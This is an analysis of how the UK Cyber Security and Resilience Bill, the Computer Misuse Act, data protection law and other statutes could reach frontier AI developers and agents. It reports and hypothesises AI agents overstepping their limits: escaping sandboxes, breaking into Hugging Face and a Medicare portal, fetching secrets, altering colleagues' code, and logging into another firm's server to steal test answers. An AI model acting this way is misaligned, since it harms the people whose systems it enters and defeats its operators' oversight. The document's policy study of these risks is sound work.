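Twelve regulators enforce the Regulations, each in its own sector. For example, the energy department and Ofgem oversee electricity and gas in Great Britain, while the environment department and the Drinking Water Inspectorate oversee English water companies. The Information Commission, formerly the Information Commissioner's Office, regulates digital providers and would also take on managed service providers. Ofcom would run the regime for data centres. The November 2025 text made Ofcom a joint regulator with the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose department Burnham has since dissolved.

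The government defends this arrangement by arguing that a power station and a search engine have different weaknesses, but it acknowledges that enforcement has been inconsistent. The arrangement also means that no single regulator would see every use of an AI model. If one model helped to run water pumps, hospital scanners and railway signals, three regulators would each see part of its use, and none of them specialises in AI.

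Regulators can already demand information from the organisations they oversee, inspect them or have someone else do so, and order them to correct failings. The maximum fine is £17 million. According to Felix in *Building a resilient nation*, the Bill would change this to £17 million or 4 per cent of global turnover, in line with data protection law. At 4 per cent, a developer with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined £400 million, far above the $1 million per violation that California can impose under SB 53. The Bill would also let regulators recover the full cost of supervision through regular fees on the organisations they oversee, which would help small regulators afford specialists.

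### What ministers could change later

The minister explained that Part 3 of the Bill would let ministers add sectors, impose new security requirements and issue a code of practice (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*). This flexibility is the Bill's main appeal as a stopgap. But in a debate on the Bill, a minister called the scope of the Regulations "precise" and said, "We regulate only where we must" (Westminster Brief).

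The law also limits regulations under Part 3 to the security and resilience of network and information systems that people use in carrying on essential activities, and a court could strike down regulations that went beyond the parent Act. Ministers could plausibly use the power to make an AI company protect the servers that answer a hospital's queries. But they could not easily use it to make the company test whether its model helps people build biological weapons, because a model can give that help while every server is secure and working normally.

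Ministers could influence regulators more quickly through a *statement of strategic priorities*, a public document listing objectives that all the regulators would have to try to achieve. If one of those objectives concerned the use of AI agents in critical systems, the Drinking Water Inspectorate might ask every water company how it limits what its agents can do. The statement would create no duties for developers, but operators would probably pass some of the questions on to them.

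Part 4 deals with emergencies. In the November 2025 text, ministers could direct a regulated company or a regulator to act when threats relating to network and information systems put national security at risk. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the company would have to put the direction ahead of its other duties. These provisions may have changed since. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (26 August 2026) includes a government proposal to redescribe the power as one for "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests", without mentioning threats relating to network and information systems. That wording is from the Bill's overview, which only summarises the clauses that create the power, so the power's scope depends on the current text of Part 4.

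Royal Assent alone would bring few of these changes into effect. Most also need *commencement regulations*, with which ministers switch on a part of an Act at a date they choose, and some need further regulations to supply the detail:

| Part of the regime | In force in early December 2026 | Change under the Cyber Bill | What the change still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of essential services | Covered since 2018 | Wider incident reporting | Royal Assent and commencement regulations |
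| Cloud services, search engines and marketplaces | Covered since 2018 | New wording for the security duty, wider reporting | Royal Assent and commencement regulations |
| Data centres, managed service providers, large load controllers | Not covered as such | Covered above the size thresholds | Royal Assent and commencement regulations |
| Critical suppliers | No power to designate | Regulators can designate them | Royal Assent, commencement regulations, and further regulations to set their duties |
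| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 24 hours, then a full report by 72 hours | Royal Assent and commencement regulations |
| Maximum fine | £17 million | £17 million or 4 per cent of global turnover | Royal Assent and commencement |
| Ministers' power to add sectors and requirements | None | Regulations under Part 3 | Royal Assent for the power, then regulations for each change |
| Statement of strategic priorities | None | Regulators must pursue its objectives | Royal Assent, with the power starting in month 2 |
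| National security directions | None | Ministers can direct companies and regulators | Royal Assent and commencement regulations |

### Could the rules reach a frontier developer?

Suppose a large Californian developer sells access to its model over the internet to an English water company, which uses it to read sensor data and recommend pump settings. The water company is an operator of an essential service, so the Regulations already bind it. Neither the Regulations nor the Bill's list of additions includes model training, so the rules would apply to the developer only if its business also fits one of their existing categories.

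It comes closest to being a cloud service. The Bill defines a cloud computing service as one that gives access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", which include software and servers. Customers must be able to use the service remotely, on demand and without help from the provider's staff. Access to a model generally works this way. The water company opens an account and sends requests from its own computers. The developer's servers handle them alongside requests from thousands of other customers, and the developer uses more servers when demand rises.

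The Bill's wording favours treating model access as a cloud service but does not settle the question. The developer could argue that it sells answers, not computing resources, and uses servers only to produce them. But much ordinary cloud software also runs on the provider's servers and returns a result to the customer, and the Bill's mention of software makes it hard to exclude. In August 2026, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services to probe whether the list already includes large language models and chatbots, according to the 14 August edition of UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Peers table probing amendments to make ministers explain what a bill means, and this one would have been unnecessary if the answer were obvious.

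The Regulations have covered cloud services since 2018, so if access to a model counts as one, large developers selling it in Britain may already owe security duties to the Information Commission. How the customer buys access also matters. If the water company reaches the model through another firm's cloud platform, that firm is the more obvious provider of the cloud service. If the developer installs a copy of the model on the water company's own servers, there is no shared pool of resources and probably no cloud service.

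The data centre test applies to whoever provides a "physical structure" that houses IT equipment, together with supporting infrastructure such as electricity and cooling. A developer that rents computing power from a cloud company provides no such structure, so the duties would fall on the data centre's provider instead. The test also covers only data centre services provided in the UK, so it would not apply if servers in Virginia handled the water company's requests.

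A developer that built its own data centre in Britain would probably come within the rules. If the centre served only the developer's own business, the threshold would be 10 megawatts, which a site large enough to train a frontier model would easily exceed. If the developer also ran models there for paying customers, the threshold might be 1 megawatt. Data centres are the only category that could cover the computers on which a developer trains and tests a model before release. However, the operator's duty would be to secure the data centre service, and the model's capabilities would not affect whether the rules apply.

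The developer would be a managed service provider only if its contract with the water company were for "ongoing management of information technology systems" and it connected to the company's systems to do that work. Ordinary model access meets neither condition, because the developer doesn't manage the company's IT systems and the company connects to the developer's. The developer would probably qualify if it sold an AI agent that logged into the water company's network every night to install updates and look for intruders.

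Under the explanatory notes, a firm that remotely manages the IT systems used to monitor industrial equipment is a managed service provider, but a firm that supplies the industrial control system and does no IT management is not. An AI agent that resets office passwords might therefore bring its developer into scope, while one that only adjusts pumps might not, even though the second could do far more damage. Some of the amendments would instead have narrowed the category to firms with administrative control over a customer's systems, to exclude help desks and software support.

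### The critical supplier test

If none of those categories fits, the water regulator could consider designating the developer as a critical supplier. It would have to be satisfied on five points:

1. The developer supplies goods or services directly to the water company.
2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the water supply, or essential services at the developer's other customers.
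4. The disruption would probably have a "significant impact" on the economy or on everyday life in at least part of the UK.
5. The developer is not already regulated for the same service.

An AI developer that sells model access over the internet relies on such systems. Whether the supply is direct depends on the contract. If the water company bought its pump software from an engineering firm that paid for the model, the developer would be supplying the water company only indirectly, and the water regulator could not designate it. In UK Parliament's *Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee*, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed covering supply through intermediaries. Without such a change, a developer could often stay outside the test by selling through other firms. But if it sold through a large cloud platform, it would be supplying a regulated digital provider directly, and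 the Information Commission could consider designating it.

The potential for disruption depends on how the water company uses the model. An outage might interrupt the water supply if the model controls the pumps and nobody can quickly take over, but not if it only drafts replies to complaints. According to the explanatory notes, a supplier can also qualify when attackers could use its systems as a route into the operator's, even if the supply itself never stops. The developer would fit that description if an attacker could take over its systems and send false instructions to the pumps.

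The regulator must also consider whether the water company could get the service elsewhere. Several developers sell comparable models, which counts against designating any one of them. But a company that has spent a year testing one model with its pumps may be unable to replace it safely at short notice. In a similar example from the notes, a water utility relies on one firm's sensors for real-time monitoring. The regulator designates the firm, then revokes the designation once the utility has moved to a different system.

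Disruption to one water company's pumps might not be enough to show a significant impact on society. The regulator would have a better case for designating the developer if many operators depended on the same model, because the test also covers disruption to essential services across the developer's customers. The regulator must then consider whether the operators' own duties could deal with the risk. If a water company can keep the model away from the controls, or switch to manual operation within minutes, the regulator may have no good reason to designate the developer.

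The most important restriction may be that a regulator cannot designate a company as a critical supplier for a cloud service that already makes it a regulated digital provider. If access to the model is a cloud service, the water regulator could not designate a large developer for selling it, and the Information Commission would supervise the developer instead. If access is not a cloud service, the regulator could still designate the developer, but designation alone would not impose security duties. Clause 12 does not set those duties, and the minister told MPs that ministers would define them in secondary legislation after consultation, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12*.

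### What a regulated developer would owe

If the Information Commission treated the developer as a cloud provider and the Bill's changes were in force, the developer would have to secure the systems it uses to serve the model. This would be an improvement because those systems must hold the model's weights, so the developer would have a legal reason to protect the weights whether or not they contain personal data. If hackers broke in and took over customers' accounts, the developer would have to notify the Commission within 24 hours. However, the security duty covers only systems that the developer relies on to provide its service, so it would not cover the weights of an unreleased model on a separate research cluster.

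The reporting duty fits much less well when the model causes the harm. For example, the model might misread a sensor and recommend a pump setting that cuts off a town's water, even though nobody has hacked the developer and its servers are working normally. The water company would have to report the incident if the disruption were significant. The developer might not have to report anything, even if it had seen the same mistake at three other companies.

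A regulator might argue that the developer has to report as well. The Bill extends the definition of an incident to adverse effects on the *operation* of a system, and the model is software that forms part of the developer's system. On this reading, a model that malfunctions, or an agent that ignores its instructions, has adversely affected the system's operation. The reading is reasonable, but it would not cover a model that does what a malicious customer wants. If the model writes working instructions for an attack on a power station, it has not disrupted the operation or weakened the security of the developer's systems.

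Harm to outsiders is also hard to bring under these rules. When a digital provider decides whether an incident is significant, it must consider the impact on the systems of "users of the service", and on the economy and society more widely. But it has to do this only if the incident has affected the systems behind its own service. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's network may leave those systems untouched. Only the victim would then have to report the incident, and only if it is a regulated organisation. The government's amendment of 19 October 2026, which became the clause on AI agents, is aimed at such incidents.

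The developer would not have to assess whether the model is dangerous before releasing it, let AISI test it or keep its risk below any threshold. The security duty would apply to the model only once the developer put it into service, after deciding to release it.

A national security direction could come closer to controlling the model itself. If foreign hackers had taken control of the developer's service and were using it to attack British hospitals, a minister might be able to order the developer to suspend the service in the UK. Under the November 2025 text, the threat would have to relate to network and information systems, as this one does. A direction would be much harder to justify if the threat were a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. The minister could direct only companies that the regime regulates, so a developer could first dispute whether it was a cloud provider.

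## The new clause on AI agents

According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the Cyber Bill set no standards for the use of AI when ministers introduced it, which some people considered a missed opportunity. By the autumn of 2026, peers were trying to add such standards. Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor, tabled three amendments linked to statutory powers for AISI, partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend new sectors for regulation as threats emerged. The government rejected a single regulator. In October it tabled a narrower measure, a clause on investigating incidents in which somebody may have lost oversight or control of an AI agent.

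### From the speech to the clause

Narayan announced the government's plans on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London. He called it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like a recent breach in Australian healthcare, ITPro reported. Much of what he announced needed no legislation. He extended the work of two pilot programmes that had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments. According to his written statement that day, officials were also starting to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. They were working with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department.

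He was less definite about the Bill itself. Infosecurity Magazine reported that amendments would address "loss-of-control" risks, and quoted him as saying the plans included reporting near misses and properly reviewing serious incidents. In the written statement, however, ministers were only "considering" how to strengthen the Bill, and would discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

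Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that protections would be "considered", strengthening the Bill "explored" and near-miss reporting "looked at". She complained that the plans contained no new power, no timetable and no duty on developers, which was fair at the time. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled a clause that would create a new power. Telecompaper reported that the aim was to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, and that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. Most of the consultation would therefore come after Parliament had voted.

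The Lords agreed to the clause at report stage on 26 October and gave the Bill its third reading on 2 November. MPs had a chance to examine the clause on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments. They voted by 260 to 98 to reject Lords Amendment 108, according to Ayes and Noes, a website that tracks Commons votes. Smith, writing two days before the report stage debate, had expected that debate to be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause.

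That vote was almost certainly about something else. The 260 included 258 Labour MPs, no Labour MP voted the other way, and governments do not normally ask their own MPs to vote down a government clause. Miller, writing after the debate, also describes the AI agent clause as part of the Bill. Readers can check the Commons Hansard for 24 November to confirm that MPs accepted the clause and to see whether they changed its wording.

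Because the two Houses disagreed about at least one amendment, the Bill had to return to the Lords. At that stage the Houses normally debate only the parts still in dispute, so the AI agent clause should be settled if MPs accepted it. On 1 December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming". Nobody could use the clause until the Bill received Royal Assent.

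### What the clause covers

The clause concerns a compromise of a relevant system that "is or may be attributable to" loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. Each part of this wording affects how many incidents the clause covers.

A *compromise* ordinarily means that a system's security has already failed, for example because an intruder has got in or somebody has altered data without permission. This seems narrower than the Bill's definition of an incident, which includes events merely capable of having an adverse effect. The *relevant system* is most naturally one that a regulated organisation relies on to provide its service, such as a hospital's patient records system or the software that controls a water company's pumps.

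The words "is or may be" sensibly set a low threshold. Suppose the settings on a water company's pumps are changed through the account that the company created for its maintenance agent. The agent may have exceeded its instructions, or a hacker may have stolen its password. Investigators would often have to examine the records to find out which, and they could not do so if the clause first required proof of the cause. But the words also set no minimum probability. If a company has agents working throughout its network, almost any unexplained compromise may be attributable to one of them, and the clause could gradually become a general power to investigate security incidents at companies that use a lot of AI.

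*Oversight* and *control* are different, and losing either is enough. The water company loses oversight if its monitoring software fails overnight and the agent carries on working unobserved. It loses control if an engineer watches the agent shutting down pumps and cannot stop it. The clause does not define either word, but guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre comes closer to explaining what they require in practice. It advises organisations not to deploy an agent if they cannot "understand, monitor or contain" what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. By that standard, a company could lose oversight even while a member of staff was watching the screen, if the agent worked too fast for anyone to follow.

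Ministers will define an *AI agent* in regulations. Miller distinguishes an agent from ordinary software by the fact that it "decides for itself what to do next", which is a sensible start but difficult to turn into law. A simple program that restarts a pump whenever the pressure drops also acts towards a goal without human direction. If the definition covers that program, the clause will apply to automation that water companies have used for decades, but if it covers only systems built on large language models, it may soon be out of date. Regulations are easier to revise than an Act, which is a reason to put the definition there. However, Parliament has approved a power over AI agents before the term has been defined, and it will not be able to amend the definition when ministers produce one.

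### Powers to investigate

The clause provides for inspectors, searches, tests and interviews, backed by penalties. In the case of the pumps, inspectors might search the water company's records for the instructions staff gave the agent and the actions it took, and interview the engineer who decided which systems the agent could access. They might also test the agent in a copy of the system to see whether it made the same changes. An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so a test that failed to reproduce the fault would not rule out the agent as the cause.

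Regulators can already inspect a water company and demand information from it, mainly to check whether it is meeting its duties. An investigation under the new clause would be more useful when a company had met all its duties but its AI agent had failed anyway, because other companies may be running the same agent with the same precautions.

None of these is a power to switch an agent off. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity and access software, responded to Narayan's speech by asking for the Bill to consider kill switches, saying that "everyone wants a 'big red button'" for rogue agents. A regulator could still use its existing powers to order an operator to correct a failing, and the Bill's national security directions might cover the most serious emergencies. But inspectors would generally investigate after the damage was done.

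The clause's most important limit is that its powers apply only to *regulated persons*, the organisations that the Regulations and the Bill cover. This excludes supermarkets and most other private businesses, however much they depend on agents. The clause keeps to the approach of the Regulations, which a minister called "a targeted security intervention" in a debate on the Bill (Westminster Brief). But in a report published on 16 November, the Lords National Resilience Committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber security regulation and said the government "appears complacent" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

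Training AI models does not in itself make a developer a regulated person. It could become one as a cloud provider or under the critical supplier test, and Smith's charge of overreach depends largely on the critical supplier test. Until then, inspectors could demand the water company's records but not the developer's. If the company uses its agent over the internet, it may have only the requests it sent and the results it received. The developer may know that the agent made the same mistake for other customers, or that the fault appeared after a model update.

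This fits awkwardly with Narayan's argument on 12 October that Britain increasingly depends on technology developed abroad, and that control over it was a question of "democratic power" as well as national security. The clause gives the state more control over British organisations that use such technology, but possibly none over the foreign companies that build it. Because the clause applies only to regulated persons, it largely bears out Polo's warning that new duties might fall only on the victims, at least until a regulator or court decides that a particular developer comes within the regime.

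### The four planned measures

The government published a factsheet on the clause, *Agentic AI resilience measures*, and updated it on 3 November, the day after the Bill's third reading in the Lords. The factsheet sets out four measures: security requirements, notice to affected organisations, preservation of evidence and expert review of incidents. In it, the government also states that the measures are not a general framework for AI. The regulations are therefore unlikely to deal with biased hiring software, deepfakes or help with biological weapons, and a minister who later tried to use the clause for those purposes would have to justify departing from the factsheet.

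Of the four, security requirements would do the most to prevent incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre's guidance on agents already covers much of what they would probably contain. The centre advises organisations to give an agent the minimum access it needs, for the shortest time, and to confine it to a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. For higher-risk uses, it also recommends real-time monitoring and named people or groups responsible for the agent's actions, according to the technology news site DIGIT. At present, regulated organisations can treat all this as advice. If ministers put it into regulations, a water company would have to justify giving an agent unrestricted access to its pump controls.

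Such requirements concern how an organisation uses an agent. They would not oblige a developer to train models that are less likely to exceed their instructions, unless the developer were also a regulated person. Even then, requirements about the security of the developer's systems might not cover the model's behaviour.

Notifying affected organisations would help most when an agent moves from one network to another. If an IT contractor's agent escaped its sandbox and entered two hospitals' systems, the hospitals could start looking for damage once the contractor told them. The Bill already requires managed service providers to warn customers probably affected by an incident, so a new duty would add most by covering organisations that are not customers. But an organisation can't give notice until it detects the problem, which can take a long time. Neal Swaelens, who runs the AI security company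 Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to be detected and disclosed.

Preserving evidence matters because systems commonly delete or overwrite old logs to save space, and a short-lived agent may leave little behind once it finishes its task. But a duty to preserve evidence achieves little if the organisation never recorded any. Swaelens argued that mandatory reporting would need proper oversight of what agents do while they run, and the same applies to preserving evidence. In Miller's account, the misconduct of his company's agents occurred 50 to 100 steps into their tasks, so a record of only the original instruction and the final result would probably not have shown it. To be useful, the regulations would have to state what an organisation must record and how long it must keep the records.

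Expert review would come closest to what Narayan promised on 12 October, when he said he wanted serious AI incidents properly reviewed so that lessons could be shared. AISI is the obvious source of experts, since none of the twelve regulators specialises in AI. But it still has no statutory basis, so its role would depend on what the regulations allowed. If the developer were outside the regime, reviewers could request information about its model but could not require the developer to provide it.

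Narayan's October list also included near misses, which the four measures leave out. Ministers might still add near-miss reporting through another power in the Bill, but by early November they were no longer presenting it as part of their plans for AI agents.

### Three difficult cases

When MPs debated the clause in November, Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what it would capture. According to Miller, he replied that he might have to write to her. One example would be a water company whose maintenance agent ignored a restriction and switched off the pump alarms. The company is a regulated person, and it would have suffered a compromise and lost control of the agent. Ministers had tabled the clause five weeks earlier and should have had a case like this ready. An answer would also have had some legal value, because judges may consult a clear ministerial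 statement to Parliament when the wording of an Act is ambiguous. The clause is ambiguous about several likely situations.

Suppose a hospital gives an unsupervised agent full access to its appointment system to remove duplicate bookings, and the agent deletes thousands of genuine ones. Miller argues that the clause misses cases like this because "you can't lose oversight you never had". On a literal reading he is right about oversight, but the hospital may still have lost control. If it told the agent to delete only duplicates, it arguably lost control when the agent went further. If it gave the agent broad permission to tidy the system as it saw fit, it is harder to say what control the hospital lost. A hospital that took less care would therefore have a stronger argument that the clause did not apply.

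Judges try to avoid absurd results like this when the wording allows, and they might read "loss" as including a failure to have any oversight in the first place. Investigators could also begin work because the incident *may* be attributable to a loss of oversight, and discover only later that there had never been any. But it would be unsatisfactory if they then had to argue about whether they could continue. Ministers have no reason to treat this situation as rare, since the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance recognises that an agent may operate without human review, as well as with people approving each action in advance or monitoring it and stepping in when necessary. If the final text gives ministers enough freedom to define the clause's terms, they could resolve the problem by providing in the regulations that an organisation loses oversight if it runs an agent without adequate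 supervision.

Near misses are a clearer gap. Suppose a water company's agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems and the company's defences stopped it, as happened at Miller's firm, HelmGuard. The clause would not apply, because no system would have been compromised, even though the company had plainly lost control of the agent. Miller says organisations would report such an event voluntarily, if at all. This is a serious weakness in a clause designed to help the government learn, because a failed attempt can reveal the same fault in an agent as a successful one, without the harm.

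Some events that seem like near misses may count as compromises. HelmGuard's agents, for example, changed colleagues' code, although nobody seems to have been harmed. If an agent made unapproved changes to the code that runs a water company's pumps, a regulator could reasonably argue that it had compromised the system even if no pump failed. A definition of *compromise* in the regulations would settle this and is worth asking for in the consultation.

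The hardest case is an agent that comes from outside. Suppose a developer is testing an agent in California, and the agent escapes and breaks into a British hospital's patient records. The clause does not appear to require the hospital to have owned or controlled the agent. The hospital's system has been compromised and the developer has lost control, so the incident fits the wording well. Inspectors could search the hospital's records and interview its staff, but the staff would know little beyond which files the agent opened. The developer would know what the test was for, how the agent escaped and whether it had attacked anyone else, but it could refuse to answer unless it were a regulated person.

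If the agent belonged to the hospital's IT contractor, inspectors could probably question both the hospital and the contractor, because the Bill brings larger managed service providers into the regime. The clause would work much better in that case, although the risk to patients might be the same.

An agent that a criminal sends to attack the hospital may be outside the clause, because nobody has lost oversight or control of it as long as it does what the criminal wants. Yet the National Cyber Security Centre has recorded a marked rise in this kind of attack since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). In these incidents, attackers connect AI models to conventional hacking tools so that the models can plan an attack, examine the results and adapt their next attempt. The hospital would still have to report a significant attack under the ordinary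 rules. Inspectors might also be able to use the clause at first, because the attack can look the same from inside the hospital's network whether or not someone controls the agent. Once they had established that a person was directing it, they would no longer have a reason to use the clause.

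## Other laws that could serve as stopgaps

Several laws besides the Cyber Bill could serve as stopgaps. Those on hacking, personal data, consumer devices, financial stability and defective products already apply to AI companies in some circumstances, or soon could. Parliament wrote none of them with frontier models in mind, so each is worth checking against the seven duties that UK law does not specifically place on developers: assessing catastrophic risks, outside testing, protecting model weights, reporting incidents, controlling internal use, obeying stop orders and compensating victims.

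### The Computer Misuse Act

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is Britain's main law against hacking, and it binds everybody. A prosecutor would not have to show that an AI developer was a cloud provider or a critical supplier before charging it. Section 1 makes unauthorised access an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, if three things are true:

1. A person causes a computer to perform a function, intending to gain access to a program or data.
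2. The person has no authority for that access.
3. The person knows this at the time.

The offence does not require an intention to target any particular computer, so somebody who tells an AI agent to break into any hospital it can find commits it, just as if they had typed the commands themselves. The Act works much less well when an agent breaks in without being told to.

Suppose an engineer in a developer's London office tells an agent to solve a set of test problems and leaves it running overnight. The agent works out that another company has the answers, finds a leaked password and logs in to that company's server without authorisation. Perhaps nobody has committed an offence. The engineer only wanted the problems solved, and did not know when starting the agent that it would enter anyone else's system. The agent cannot be guilty either. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal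 experts that explains how English law applies to new technology, starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*.

Proving that the engineer saw the risk and ignored it would not be enough for a conviction under section 1. The Crown Prosecution Service's guide for prosecutors, *Computer Misuse Act*, explains that the section requires knowledge and that "mere recklessness is not sufficient". After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* considered how the section would apply to similar conduct and found that the necessary intention appeared to be missing. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) is more cautious and says it is "untested" how knowledge and intent apply to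 whoever runs an autonomous agent.

The prosecution would have a stronger case once somebody at the developer noticed the unauthorised access. If the engineer saw the login in the logs the next morning and told the agent to continue, they would be causing the computer to perform new functions while knowing that the access was unauthorised. If they merely left the agent running, guilt would be harder to prove. A company that does not monitor its agents is therefore less exposed to prosecution than one that does, and a safety law should do the opposite. Prosecuting the company itself is harder still, because the court must generally find that somebody senior had the guilty mind, and senior managers rarely know what one agent is doing overnight.

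Two more serious offences do cover recklessness. Section 3 deals with unauthorised acts that impair a computer, its programs or its data, and carries up to ten years in prison. Section 3ZA deals with serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, and carries up to 14 years, or life if the act causes or risks death, injury or serious damage to national security. Recklessness about the damage is enough for either offence, so they seem better suited to AI accidents, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. If the agent had crashed the other company's server after logging in, the engineer's indifference to that danger would not make them guilty unless they also knew that the agent's actions were unauthorised.

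Prosecutors might also use section 3A, which makes it an offence to supply an "article", including any program or data, believing that somebody is likely to use it for hacking. A developer that publishes the weights of a highly capable model probably does believe that some users will hack with it, so the section might cover the developer if a court read it literally. But under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the supplier developed the article solely for crime, whether it is on sale through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. These factors all weigh against prosecuting the developer of a general-purpose model. The section is better suited to prosecuting a firm that strips out a model's safeguards and sells the result to criminals.

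The Computer Misuse Act covers conduct abroad more easily than the NIS Regulations do. It requires a significant link with the part of the UK where the case is brought, and for unauthorised access, the target computer's presence there is enough. A developer's employee in California could therefore commit the offence against a hospital in Leeds, although the British authorities would need to have them extradited. An engineer in London could also commit it against a company in California.

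TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion article, argues more optimistically that accountability returns to the people and organisations that created the conditions for an agent's action, and that existing cybercrime and data protection laws address much of what is happening. That overstates the reach of the Computer Misuse Act, because creating the conditions for a break-in is not an element of any offence in it. The argument is stronger for data protection. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence, punishable only by a fine, to obtain personal data knowingly *or recklessly* without the consent of the organisation that controls it. If the agent had copied patient records, and the engineer knew that similar agents had escaped before, a prosecutor could at least argue recklessness.

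In the King's Speech of May 2026, the government announced that it would reform the Computer Misuse Act through the National Security Bill. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the reform would create a Cyber Crime Risk Order to control the behaviour of cyber criminals, and a power to search people who may be hiding evidence for suspects. It would also give more legal protection to security researchers, who risk committing an offence if they probe a system for weaknesses without permission. The CyberUp Campaign has spent years asking for a statutory defence for them. Its proposed defence would require, among other conditions, that the benefits of the work outweigh the harm and that the researcher take all reasonable steps to minimise the risk, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). After the King's Speech, the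 campaign said the test was whether the legislation delivered a clear and workable defence (Tarre, 2026, *UK outlines cyber & AI regulatory overhaul in King's Speech*).

These changes concern people who mean to get into a system. They might help a security firm that uses an AI agent to look for flaws in good faith, but they would not make anyone liable for an agent's unplanned break-in. Parliament could create that liability by making it an offence to run an agent recklessly without adequate containment, which would in effect create a criminal duty to control internal use. Italy adopted a measure in September 2026 on criminal liability for certain AI safety failures, according to The Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The British Act imposes none of the seven duties.

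### Data protection law

Data protection law applies to developers much more easily. It binds *controllers*, who decide why and how to use personal data, and *processors*, who handle it on a controller's behalf. It also binds companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the UK. A developer is a controller when it trains a model on personal data, and will often be a processor when a hospital runs patient records through that model. The regulator is the Information Commission, which still uses the initials ICO. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (November 2026), it said Meta was responsible for complying with the law "like any organisation developing or deploying AI agents".

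This body of law contains a partial version of five of the seven missing duties. The least familiar of the five is a form of risk assessment. Before a company uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, it must assess the danger and how to reduce it. If the risk would still be high after those measures, the company must consult the ICO before it starts. This is the nearest thing in UK law to compulsory scrutiny of an AI system before release. But the assessment concerns the risks of using the data, so it would not cover whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. The company also does not have to publish it.

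The duty to keep personal data secure might also cover a model's weights. Models can memorise passages from their training data, including names and addresses, and specialists disagree about whether this makes the weights personal data. If a British court decided that it did, the existing duty would require many developers to secure their weights.

The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach to the ICO applies only to controllers, but a processor must tell the controller without undue delay. If hackers took patient records from a developer's servers, the developer would have to tell the hospital, and the hospital would have to tell the ICO and, if the risk to patients was high, the patients too. The law also lets the ICO order a company to stop using data unlawfully and individuals claim compensation for financial loss or distress.

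The maximum fine for failing to report a breach is half the maximum for a serious security failure. The ICO also often stops at a reprimand, which may embarrass the organisation but carries no fine. In October 2026, it reprimanded two Welsh organisations after a ransomware attack in which criminals took the personal information of 3,300 people, most of them children. The ICO used the headline of its announcement to warn that "Password1" is not an appropriate password. If failings that basic end in a reprimand, a developer might reasonably doubt that the ICO would impose anything near the maximum fine for a subtler mistake with an AI agent.

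The ICO plans to write a code of practice on AI and separate guidance on AI agents in 2026/27. It could use them to explain in more detail how companies should secure, for example, an agent that reads people's emails. But they can only cover how the law applies to personal data.

### Product security law

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 covers consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network, such as smart speakers, doorbells and phones. Since April 2024, manufacturers have had to stop using universal default passwords, publish how people can report security flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. Importers and distributors also have duties. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can stop the sale of a product that breaks the rules, have it recalled, and fine the company up to £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide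 revenue, whichever is higher.

A smart speaker with an AI assistant is a consumer connectable product, but the model that answers questions from a server in another country is not. The model's developer would therefore have duties under the Act only if it also made, imported or distributed the device. Even then, those duties would cover passwords, security flaws and updates, not the model's capabilities. Ministers can add security requirements through secondary legislation, but these must concern the security of connectable products and their users. They could probably require the assistant in a child's toy to resist hackers, but they could not require its developer to assess catastrophic risks. The Act contains a version of only one of the seven missing duties, the duty to obey a stop order, and that version applies to devices.

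Northern Ireland has somewhat stricter product rules because parts of the EU AI Act apply there under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade with the region. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the Act mainly applies where AI is "closely integrated" into a physical product on the Northern Ireland market, such as a toy, a medical device or a smart speaker. Rules on prohibited uses of AI took effect for these products on 10 November 2026. They do not cover chatbots or other standalone AI software, so frontier developers have few extra obligations in Northern Ireland.

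### Critical third parties in finance

Britain already supervises some large technology companies directly because banks depend on them. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then jointly oversee the supplier. They can demand information from it, assess its resilience and make binding rules for it, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

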